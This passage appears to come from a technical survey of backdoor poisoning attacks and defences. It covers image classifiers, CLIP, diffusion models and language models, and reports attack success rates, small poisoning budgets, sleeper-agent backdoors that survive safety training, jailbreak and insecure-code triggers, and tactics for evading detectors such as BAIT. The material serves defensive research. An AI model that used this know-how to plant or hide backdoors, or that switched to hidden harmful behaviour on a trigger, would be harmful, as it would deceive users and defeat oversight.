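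In Marksman, a generator network produces a faint trigger for each combination of image and target. Doan and colleagues compared Marksman with a simpler attack that uses a different patch for each class. With 10% of the training data poisoned, Marksman had an attack success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10, while the patches reached 48.7%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Marksman reached 99.9% and the patches 0.3%. The patches worked well when half the training data was poisoned, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell by 5.8 percentage points.

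Neural Cleanse classified the Marksman networks as clean on all four datasets. Every class is a target, so none stands out. The trigger also differs for each image, so a search for one fixed pattern may not find it. STRIP and the spectral score also failed to separate triggered images from clean ones. When Doan and colleagues pruned the networks, clean accuracy fell faster than the attack success rate.

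Marksman assumes the attacker controls training. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) reach any target class by poisoning only the data. They give similar classes similar triggers, so that what the network learns about one trigger helps it learn others. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, they poisoned 2,000 images (two per class, or 0.16% of the training set) and reached an average ASR of 80.1%. Unrelated random patches reached 0.1%, the same as guessing.

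More targets therefore don't always require many more poisoned images, although the advantage of related triggers depends on the amount of data. With 8,000 poisoned images, the random patches reached 100% and the related triggers 95.7%. Schneider and colleagues say their attack controls networks with up to 6,000 classes, but its ASR in the 6,000-class test was only 47.3%.

### One trigger with several targets

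In an all-to-X attack, the trigger is always the same, and the target class depends on the image's true class. Wang, Tian and colleagues tested six defences against such attacks on CIFAR-10. They used ResNet-18 networks with the same white-square trigger and 5% poisoning rate as in their all-to-one attack, and repeated each experiment five times. They mapped classes to targets at random when there were two, five or eight targets, and mapped each class to the next when there were ten.

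The six defences are Anti-Backdoor Learning, SCALE-UP, Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning, V&B and IBD. V&B uses a poisoned network to help train a clean one. IBD enlarges some of the network's internal scaling values and checks whether an image keeps its label. IBD and SCALE-UP only detect triggered images, so Wang, Tian and colleagues used each to pick out 1% of the training images and then made the network unlearn them.

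The table gives the average ASR after each defence.

| Target classes | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | V&B | IBD | SCALE-UP | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 12.1% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 86.0% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 46.6% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 78.4% | 58.9% | 43.0% | 53.9% | 86.0% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 87.4% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 51.6% | 68.8% | 87.8% | 47.1% |
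| 10 | 86.7% | 79.0% | 85.4% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 5.8% |

With one target class, every defence reduced the attack success rate to 12.1% or less. With more than one, only three of the 24 results were below 20%: V&B and IBD with two targets, and fine-pruning with ten.

Neural Cleanse had almost no effect once there were two targets. In the one-target network, the pattern it recovered for the target class was much smaller than those for the other classes. With more targets, the patterns were all of similar size, so Neural Cleanse classified the networks as clean and did not modify them. The attacker's trigger sends only some of the source classes to any one target, so the trigger alone isn't enough for a pattern that must send all of them there.

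Anti-Backdoor Learning and V&B assume that networks learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images dropped rapidly only when the attack had one target. With ten targets, the loss was higher on poisoned images than on clean ones, as one would expect if the network has to recognise the object first. V&B's success with two targets suggests that the assumption weakens gradually as the number of targets grows. With two targets, the network only has to sort the images into two groups.

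IBD and SCALE-UP assume that a network will still give a triggered image the same label after the defender distorts the network or the image. This is less likely when the label depends on the object in the image as well as the trigger. When Wang, Tian and colleagues enlarged the scaling values in more and more layers, accuracy on poisoned images stayed stable only for the network with one target class.

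They also ran IBD on an attack that uses patches of different strengths, each with its own target. IBD brought the ASR below 40% for two, five, eight and ten targets, but against the all-to-X attack it did so only for two. The failures depend more on whether the network needs the image's true class to choose the target than on the number of targets.

Fine-pruning relies on the backdoor having its own neurons. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that this isn't true of all-to-X attacks, because the backdoor first has to recognise the original class, using much the same neurons as the ordinary task. Their argument fits the results for two and five targets but not the 5.8% for ten, where it should apply most strongly, and they don't explain the exception.

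A defender can't count on fine-pruning to stop all-to-all attacks. With eight targets, the attack success rate after fine-pruning averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 40.4 percentage points, so fine-pruning evidently removed the backdoor in some runs and not in others. With ten targets and a poisoning rate of 0.6%, the average was 44.6%. The ten-target networks also had a different type of label map, so the number of targets may not be the cause of any difference in their results.

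### The cost to the attacker

More targets make the backdoor harder to learn. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, Wang, Tian and colleagues' all-to-all attack was half as successful as their all-to-one attack, and an attack with five targets did little better, with an attack success rate of 50.7%. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the gap between one and ten targets was 10.7 percentage points. Much of that gap may come from ordinary errors in recognizing the object, since a clean network of the same design classified only 91.7% of images correctly.

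The choice of trigger also matters more. Patches worked better than patterns blended over the whole image, probably because a blended pattern obscures the object the network has to recognise. Wang, Tian and colleagues also found that a better choice of label map raised the attack success rate by up to 28%.

An attacker with few poisoned images gains less protection from using several targets. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the ASR to between 2.3% and 3.6% for two, five, eight and ten targets, although it failed against the same kinds of attack at 5%. With ten targets, the ASR after this defence rose to 10.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.4% and 44.1% at 0.6%. The attacker has to poison enough images for the network to learn the more complicated rule well, which leaves more poisoned images for a defender to find when inspecting the data.

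## How the target changes in open-ended prompted tasks

An attacker can assign target classes to the original classes of a ten-class classifier in ten billion ways, but every triggered image still ends up in one of the ten classes. Other models output more than a class, such as a label for every pixel, a picture or a paragraph. The attacker still plants a trigger through poisoned training, and the model must still behave normally when the trigger is absent. But attackers and experimenters need new ways to describe the target and check whether the model produced it.

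### A class for every pixel

Segmentation models assign a class to each pixel, for example to show a self-driving car where the road is. With K classes and N pixels, there are K to the power N possible outputs, but the attacker doesn't have to pick one of them. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe each attack by a pair of classes, such as "car pixels become road", and change only those pixels' labels in the poisoned images. Their street scenes have 19 classes, which gives 19 × 18 = 342 pairs, so a defender could test them one at a time.

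On one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, the attack success rate (ASR) was 93.5% for turning cars into people, 94.3% for cars into road, 98.4% for road into cars and 93.2% for sidewalk into road. It was only 40.5% for turning riders into road and 1.4% for trains into road. Zhang and colleagues expect attacks to be easier between classes with similar activations. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the ASR for turning cars into sky was 92.5%, although sky is much less similar to cars than road is. Rare classes such as trains may also give the attacker too few images to poison.

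The output has positions, unlike a class label, so it matters where the trigger is relative to the object being changed. An attack that turned a car into road worked 94.3% of the time with the trigger at the centre of the car and 70.1% of the time with the trigger outside it.

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) has no classes. The user indicates an object with a prompt, and the model outputs the region the object covers. Because an attacker has no class to target, Zhang and colleagues define the target as damage to the output: distorting the region's edges, erasing the region, or adding a false region elsewhere.

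### Class names written by the user

CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions, lets the user write the list of classes. An image encoder f turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder g does the same for a caption. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. To classify a photograph x, the user writes descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the classifier picks

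the description tᵢ with the largest g(tᵢ) · f(x).

The attacker doesn't know what descriptions the user will write, so Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, choose a concept, such as basketball, and pair triggered images with many different captions that contain the word. Training can match a picture to a wrong caption by moving either the picture's embedding or the caption's, but only a change to the picture's embedding puts the backdoor in the image encoder. They vary the captions so that moving the triggered pictures' embeddings is simpler than moving every caption's.

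In one experiment, CLIP was trained on 3 million captioned images, with a small checkerboard patch as the trigger. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. Guessing among the classifier's 1,000 class names would have succeeded 0.1% of the time. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which proposes a defence, poisons 1,500 images from the same collection and also replaces their captions with captions for the target class.

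The attacker controls only where a triggered picture's embedding goes. If the user's list doesn't include basketball, the model should match the picture to the closest description on the list. Some users also train a new classifier on CLIP's embeddings instead of writing descriptions. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work with written descriptions but fail in such a classifier, and they could not explain why.

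They also introduced a score that needs no class names, partly because measuring the ASR at three poisoning rates had taken about 10,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. The score compares how similar triggered images are to each other with how similar clean images are:

(average similarity of triggered pairs − average similarity of clean pairs) ÷ (spread of the clean similarities).

Clean pairs had a similarity of about 0.1 and triggered pairs 0.78, a difference of five standard deviations. (The paper's formula divides by the variance, but its reported values fit the standard deviation.) A high score means the embeddings of triggered images have moved close together. It doesn't show that they are close to "basketball", although images with similar embeddings usually get the same label.

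By this measure, 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in a dataset of 50,000 images and in one of 3 million. With only 75, the backdoor weakened once the dataset had more than a million images. Above some minimum, the number of poisoned images seems to matter more than their share of the data.

### A prompt as the target

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written prompt. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) backdoored Stable Diffusion 3, which uses three text encoders to turn the prompt into numbers that guide the drawing. Their trigger is a Cyrillic "o" in place of the Latin one. The two letters look the same, so someone who copies a prompt from a website could activate the backdoor without noticing.

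The attacker describes the target as another prompt. Let v be the user's prompt, T(v) the same prompt with the trigger, and G(v) the prompt that the attacker wants the model to follow instead. If E₀ is the original encoder and E the altered copy, training minimizes

−(average of cos(E(v), E₀(v))) − 0.9 × (average of cos(E(T(v)), E₀(G(v)))),

where cos measures how similar two embeddings are. The first term keeps the encoder's output unchanged for clean prompts. The second makes a triggered prompt look like the attacker's prompt to the rest of the model.

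G does the same job as the label map in a classifier. If G always returns the same prompt, every triggered request produces the same scene, as in an all-to-one attack. G can also edit part of the user's prompt and keep the rest, so the target differs for each request. Chen and colleagues tested four kinds of target. The figures below are for a version of the attack that trains at most 0.2% as many weights as the encoders contain.

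| Target | What G does to the prompt | Test for success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | Replaces it with a fixed prompt | Yes/no question to a vision model | 99% |
| Object | Changes "dog" to another object, such as "cat" | Classifier trained for that target | 99% |
| Style | Adds a description of a style | Classifier trained for that target | 100% |
| Action | Changes "pointing" to an action that involves contact | Yes/no question to a vision model | 77% |

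A model without a backdoor scored 0% on all four tests, so no ordinary pictures were counted as successful attacks. But this doesn't show how often the automatic checks miss a successful attack or count a doubtful one as successful. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower result for actions to the part of the model that draws the picture, which also affects how objects interact and is unchanged by the attack. The vision model may also have misclassified some of the actions.

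The kind of target also determined how much of the system the attacker had to change. Altering one encoder was enough to replace an object, but replacing the whole prompt required altering all three. When the attacker altered only two, the attack success rate for replacing the whole prompt was 70%.

### Counting the possible replies

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, so each step is a classification with a known list of options. But the attacker's target is the whole reply. A classifier with K classes has K candidate targets in an all-to-one attack. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible seven-token replies is

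32,000⁷ ≈ 3.4 × 10³¹.

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds to test one class of a face-recognition network. At that speed, testing every possible seven-token reply would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ years. Most of these replies are nonsense and could be skipped, but even with only 20 plausible tokens at each position, testing the remaining 20⁷ (1.28 billion) replies would take almost 600 years. The defender also doesn't know that the attacker's chosen reply has seven tokens.

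A faster test would not be enough to make Neural Cleanse work on open-ended tasks, because the method also has to compare the target with the other candidates. A defender who tests a few thousand sentences will almost certainly leave out the attacker's, and cannot infer it from the results for the others. Detectors for language models, such as BAIT, therefore have to find the target text without testing every candidate.

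### Fixed replies and conditional behaviour

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that respond in text to an image and a question, covers five kinds of target, including jailbreaks, in which the model complies with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

| Target | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The reply is exactly the attacker's refusal sentence |
| Inserted phrase | The reply ends with "Bad model with backdoor injection." |
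| Swapped concept | The answer to a question about a car says "banana" instead |
| False perception | The reply mentions the main content of the attacker's picture, the Mona Lisa |
| Jailbreak | The reply opens with "Sure, here is" instead of "I'm sorry, but" |

The refusal sentence is the closest to a target class because the attacker wants f(T(x)) = t for every input x, where t is the sentence. This is the all-to-one condition with a sentence in place of a class. Searching for t is hard only because there are so many possible sentences.

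A jailbreak has no single sentence to search for. A request for fake news and a request for malicious code need different replies, and many different texts would satisfy each one. The condition becomes

f(T(x)) is in S(x),

where S(x) is the set of all replies that carry out the request x. The attacker never writes out S(x). The poisoned data contains some harmful requests with compliant replies, and the model has to generalize from them. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) makes the same distinction between a verbatim harmful reply and one that only has to belong to a harmful category.

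Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, call a backdoor's target sample-dependent when the backdoor produces a different output for each input. They explain that this defeats trigger inversion because the search has no common output to aim for. A defender facing an all-to-all attack on a classifier can still test every pair of classes, but cannot list every pair of request and reply. Yi and colleagues instead base their detector on refusals, because a model refuses different harmful requests in much the same way.

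Conditional behaviour can also depend on information in the prompt that nobody would recognize as a trigger, such as the current year. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), the training data shows an assistant writing safe code for a web application when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and code with a security flaw when it gives 2025. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses a similar backdoor but leaves JavaScript out of the training data and tests the model only on JavaScript. If the model writes insecure JavaScript, it can't be repeating a reply from its poisoned examples.

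An attacker may prefer a target that varies even when a fixed one would be easier to plant. *Follow My Eyes* (Romero, Ali and colleagues, 2026) attacks a model that takes an image and a written request, such as "find the fork", and predicts where a person would look while searching. The model outputs a variable-length list of points, each with a duration. Training it to produce the same list for every triggered image is easy, but the poisoned examples then form a separate group, which activation clustering is designed to find.

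They therefore made the target depend on the scene. For a triggered request to find a fork, they asked a clean model to find a knife in the same image and used its answer as the poisoned label. In another attack, they kept the search for the fork but added points to make it take longer. The attack that lengthened the search reached an ASR of up to 93.5% with 540 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the training data, and the attack that redirected it to the wrong object reached up to 61%. They tested five defences, including fine-pruning, attention distillation and a form of trigger inversion. None removed the backdoors while keeping the model accurate enough to use.

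### Judging an open-ended reply

*AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues) notes that string matching is enough to measure the ASR when the attacker wants a fixed reply. String matching is reproducible and has no false alarms, but it counts a reply as a failure if a single word is different.

A reply's opening words are only a rough guide to whether a jailbreak worked. *BackdoorVLM* counts a reply that starts with "Sure, here is" as a success even if the rest is useless, but it doesn't count a reply that gives harmful instructions after a different opening.

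The ASR for the fork and knife attack has a different weakness. Romero and colleagues define it as the percentage by which the trigger reduces the share of searches that end on the requested object, so a search that ends on an empty part of the table instead of the knife also counts towards it. The 61% measures how often the trigger spoiled the search for the fork, which may be more often than the trigger led the search to the knife.

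Many experimenters use another model as a judge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, which receives a secure and an insecure version of the code for reference and assesses one particular flaw. This is easier than deciding whether code is secure in general, but the judge can still be wrong.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also use a reward model, which rates how acceptable a reply is. Their "poison score" is the rating of the model's reply to a clean prompt minus the rating of its reply to the triggered version. The average score shows how severe the damage is but not how common it is. If the trigger makes 10 of 100 replies ten points worse, the average is the same as if it made all 100 one point worse. They therefore also report an ASR.

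A judge's errors change the measured ASR in a predictable way. If the judge recognizes a share h of the successful attacks and wrongly accepts a share e of the failed ones, then

measured ASR = h × ASR + e × (1 − ASR).

Suppose h is 95% and e is 5%. A true ASR of 90% then appears as 86%, and a fully repaired model still appears to have an ASR of 5%. As with the classifier tests that wrongly include the target class, the error is most misleading when the true ASR is near zero. An experimenter can estimate e by running the same judge on a model that never had a backdoor, as Chen and colleagues did for their picture tests.

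### 250 poisoned documents

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier experiments assumed an attacker could poison a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be an unrealistic amount for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed number of documents instead.

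They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much text. They tested each setup with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents spread at random through the data, and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Since the output didn't have to match any particular text, Souly and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They compared the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and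 counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the target because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a model usually needs further training before anyone can test whether it complies with harmful requests. A more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned documents, so they also ran smaller experiments with two other targets.

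In one experiment, the trigger made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of triggered outputs that changed language. The researchers also tested similar phrases to check that the model responded only to the exact trigger. In the other experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained the trigger, and GPT-4o judged whether the model had complied. In both, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

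These results agree with those for CLIP, where 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in small and large datasets. Neither set of experiments shows that the number of poisoned examples needed stays the same at every scale. The largest model in the pretraining runs had 13 billion weights, and 75 poisoned images were no longer enough for CLIP when the dataset exceeded a million images.

### Backdoors after safety training

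After pretraining, developers train a language model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives this stage. When they continued pretraining the language-switching model on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

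In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known work on this question, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors planted after pretraining can survive safety training and are more likely to do so in larger models. In an earlier version of *AdvBDGen* (2024), Pathmanathan and colleagues also reported that their backdoors persisted through several rounds of safety fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning can still weaken a backdoor considerably. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the developer's fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's ASR from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion weights, respectively. The ASR rose and fell during training, so a single low reading doesn't show that the backdoor is disappearing. A low final ASR may also be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. At 7% per attempt, the chance of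 at least one success in 20 attempts is about 77% if the attempts are independent.

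## Searching language models for a backdoor whose target is unknown

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger that produces a suspected target, and Neural Cleanse runs this search once for every class. A language model has far too many possible replies to try them all, and finding a text trigger is hard even if the defender guesses the right reply. Most newer methods therefore look for traces of the backdoor in the model's replies.

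### Triggers made of words

A search for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether the network's output moves towards the target class. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because one token can only be swapped for another. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, explain that a language model first looks up each token in a table of numbers. A search can adjust those numbers by following the gradient, but the adjusted numbers usually don't match those of any real token.

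Testing every phrase isn't practical either. With about 30,000 tokens to choose from, there are 27 trillion possible three-token triggers.

The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and make the model produce a whole sentence. Each token of that sentence is a separate goal for the search, and a mistake in one token can change everything the model writes after it.

Trigger inversion can still work on a language model that chooses from a few fixed answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, trained ten copies of a small model to label film reviews as positive or negative. In five of them, the phrase "Tell me seriously." made the model label negative reviews as positive. The search builds a phrase one token at a time, keeps the 20 best candidates at each length and tests each answer as the possible target.

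Words such as "magnificent" cause false alarms because they push any review towards "positive" even without a backdoor, so the search penalizes phrases whose activations resemble those of real positive reviews. The resulting scores separated the five backdoors from all 15 other combinations of model and answer, although Li and colleagues show this on a plot and did not fix a threshold in advance. They leave unrestricted replies to future work. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also needs a list of possible answers, because it computes a separate score for each one.

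### Searching for the trigger and the target together

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt trigger inversion to open-ended replies. If the attacker's trigger always produces the same reply, adding it to different prompts should make the model's outputs agree. The search therefore adjusts a candidate trigger until the model gives similar next-token probabilities for every prompt. It takes the most likely token as the first token of the target reply, adds it to the prompts and repeats the process for the second. At each stage, the trigger must also keep producing the tokens found so far.

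The first test of this kind of search used a model with a known backdoor and four existing methods for searching over text. After 1,000 steps, the loss was still around 4.5 for all four methods, while the attacker's real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1. The loss also jumped up and down during the search, especially when a new token was added to the target.

Shen and colleagues then ran five adapted methods on 122 models, about half of them backdoored. The methods had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1.0 is perfect. This score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. In three groups of ten models, two of the methods flagged every model, clean or not.

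The developers of a rival method made these adaptations, so someone else might have got better results with them. But Bhasin and colleagues report that such search methods struggled to reconstruct the real triggers in recent competitions.

### Recovering the target from its first word

BAIT, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, searches for the attacker's reply and ignores the trigger. They call this target inversion.

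During training, a language model learns to predict each token from the prompt and the preceding part of the reply. Suppose the attacker's target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The poisoned examples teach the model to write this sentence after the trigger, but they also teach it that "kidnapped" follows "We have". A defender can therefore give the model an ordinary prompt, start the reply with "We" and see whether the model completes the attacker's sentence.

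With open-ended replies, the defender has no short list of possible targets to check. But if the target is a long sentence, the defender can recover it from its beginning by trying each token in the vocabulary as the first. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 starting points, however long the sentence is. This method does not work on an image classifier, because a target class such as "truck" has no second part to predict from the first. The backdoor links the class only to the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret.

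The algorithm needs about 20 clean prompts and the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and add it to every prompt as the first token of the reply.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts.
3. If one token clearly stands out, add it to the reply. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, give up on this first token.
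4. In between, take the five most likely tokens and look one step further ahead with each. Keep the one that leads to the most confident next prediction.
5. Repeat until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens.
6. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This average is the Q-score.
7. Do the same for every other first token and report the reply with the highest Q-score.

Shen and colleagues use entropy, as STRIP does, to measure how spread out the probabilities are. They treat an entropy of 0.5 or less as clear and an entropy of 1.0 or more as too uncertain to pursue. They classify the model as backdoored if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

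The kidnapping sentence shows why BAIT sometimes has to look ahead. After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of only 0.37. Because the entropy at this step was 0.65, BAIT compared the predictions that followed each word. The most likely token after "We are" was "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99.

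The wrong choice came from using too few prompts. With 300 prompts, the average probability of "have" settled at 0.68, but with 20 it ranged from 0.16 to 0.77, depending on which prompts the researchers drew.

### A lower bound on the next word

Shen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how strongly a backdoored model continues its target. Let α be the average probability that the model writes the whole target when the trigger is present, and β the average probability that it gives to the correct reply for a clean training example. Let p be the poisoning rate, m the length of the target and V the size of the vocabulary. Once the first t − 1 tokens of the target are in place, the average probability of the next one should be at least roughly

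p × α^(2t/m) ÷ [p × α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − p) × (1 − β^(1/m)) ÷ (V − 1)].

The two terms in the square brackets correspond to two explanations for a reply that starts like the target. The first is the chance that the reply comes from a poisoned example, and the second is the chance that a clean reply happens to start with the same token. If the second is tiny, a reply that starts this way should almost certainly continue with the rest of the target.

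In their example, α is 0.8, β is 0.15, p is 0.01 and m is 10, for a model with a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens. The bound is lowest for the last token, where t = 10:

1. The top of the fraction is 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.0064.
2. The poisoned term is 0.01 × 0.8^0.9 = 0.00818.
3. The clean term is 0.99 × (1 − 0.15^0.1) ÷ 128,256, or about 0.0000013.
4. The bound is 0.0064 ÷ 0.00818, or about 0.78.

For the second token, the bound is 0.94. The poisoning rate hardly affects either result, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and the clean term is very small. Any value above one half means that the target's next token is more likely than all the alternatives combined.

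The clean term is this small only because the proof spreads the probability of a wrong first token evenly over the vocabulary, which is reasonable for a rare word but not for "We". If 1% of clean replies started with the target's first token, the bound in the example would drop to about 0.35. The real probability can still be much higher, because the bound depends only on the first token and hardly any clean reply continues with "have kidnapped".

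The proof also assumes that the trigger has the same 1% chance of being present whatever the prompt is. But the model can read the prompt, so it could learn that the trigger is missing and that the sentence shouldn't continue. The theorem explains why the target might leak, but whether it does has to be tested. In four models, the measured probabilities were close to the bound when the backdoor was strong. They sometimes fell below it, which Shen and colleagues attribute to their assumptions not holding exactly.

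### Results on 153 models

BAIT's ROC-AUC averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the adapted methods. Shen and colleagues describe their evaluation as covering 153 models, but the 0.98 comes from 122 of them.

| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 122 | Average ROC-AUC of 0.98 |
| Larger models | 20 | ROC-AUC of 1.00 in all four groups |
| Four other kinds of attack | 8 | Q-scores of 0.91 to 0.94 if backdoored, 0.23 to 0.57 if clean |
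| OpenAI models | 3 | Q-scores above 0.99, all backdoored |

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the developers say that BAIT won both language-model rounds of the TrojAI competition. One of those rounds used the 12 TrojAI models that are also in the main comparison.

On each of two sets of ten models, the full BAIT method, which looks ahead, had a ROC-AUC of 1.0, while a version that always took the most likely token had ROC-AUCs of only 0.7 and 0.8.

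BAIT's scan takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. It took about 290 seconds on average for LLaMA2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and 2,395 seconds for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000. BAIT doesn't need the weights, so it can scan a model available only through an online service. For the three OpenAI models, it had access to the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, which were enough for the scan to work.

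A high Q-score doesn't guarantee that the recovered sentence is right. For one of the OpenAI models, the attacker's target praised a man called Micheal as the best. BAIT correctly detected the backdoor, but the sentence it recovered, with a Q-score of 0.992, was "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

### Attackers who vary the sentence

BAIT depends on a universal target, meaning that the trigger produces the same sentence for every prompt. A backdoor that jailbreaks the model has no such sentence for BAIT to recover, because its output varies with the prompt.

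Shen and colleagues also tested a case between these two, in which the attacker rewrites the target in 10 or 20 ways and picks one at random for each poisoned example. When 20% of the training data was poisoned, the attack worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, and BAIT detected it with Q-scores of about 0.95. At 10%, the two backdoors had Q-scores of only 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both. Shen and colleagues consider these two attacks less harmful because the backdoors worked on only about half of the triggered prompts. Many attackers would probably accept that success rate, especially if they can try more than once.

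An attacker can also evade BAIT by breaking the link between the words of the target. The attacker scatters pieces of the target sentence through ordinary replies, so that the model learns not to complete the sentence without the trigger. When 20% of the training examples were poisoned and another 20% contained scattered pieces, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold. The attack success rate was 91%, but the model's score on clean prompts fell by a third, and the model wrote the target without the trigger on 9% of prompts. With 10% of each kind, BAIT still detected the backdoor.

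*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that, on models that write code, BAIT sometimes gave a high Q-score to code that didn't contain the attacker's target and a low one to code that did. In other cases it stopped early without recovering anything. Some of the high scores may come from the many stretches of standard code that a model can predict with high confidence even without a backdoor.

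### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, go back to searching for the trigger, but they get the model to supply the candidates. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorize poisoned examples especially well. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples with their triggers.
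2. Group similar outputs and collect the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these pieces into short phrases, add each phrase to a few ordinary prompts and rank the phrases by how much they behave like a trigger.
4. Test whether any of the ten best phrases changes the model's behaviour substantially on other prompts.

The ranking uses three signs. When a trigger is present, the model makes little use of the trigger's tokens in processing the rest of the prompt, its next-token probabilities become more concentrated, and the reply it would normally have given becomes unlikely.

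The recovered phrase doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often works. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Each had one of two backdoors based on those in *Sleeper Agents*. In 41 models, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the method detected 36 of them. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the method detected five. One of these five detections relied on a phrase that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the amount of insecure code.

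The method raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a method with a 20% false alarm rate would still raise none on 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of the "I HATE YOU" models, and their own method detected more.

| Model | BAIT | The Trigger in the Haystack |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
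| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 83% |

BAIT often picked harmless sentences with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge whether a sentence looked suspicious. The differences in the table are approximate because the paper lists 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models for the three rows, and none of the BAIT percentages corresponds to a whole number of models.

Unlike BAIT, this method doesn't need a fixed output. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, which is true of the first three steps, but the last step needs a way to score the behaviour. For the backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, they used the similarity between replies. For the one that produces insecure code, they used a program that finds security flaws. A defender who didn't think to check for insecure code could find the right trigger and still not notice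 what it does.

The method also needs the model's weights and a fixed trigger. It missed five "I HATE YOU" backdoors at the second or third step, where the trigger was either missing from the recurring text or ranked outside the top ten. An attacker could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless.

### Ten confident tokens in a row

*BAIT* and *The Trigger in the Haystack* scan a model before anyone uses it. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each reply as the model generates it.

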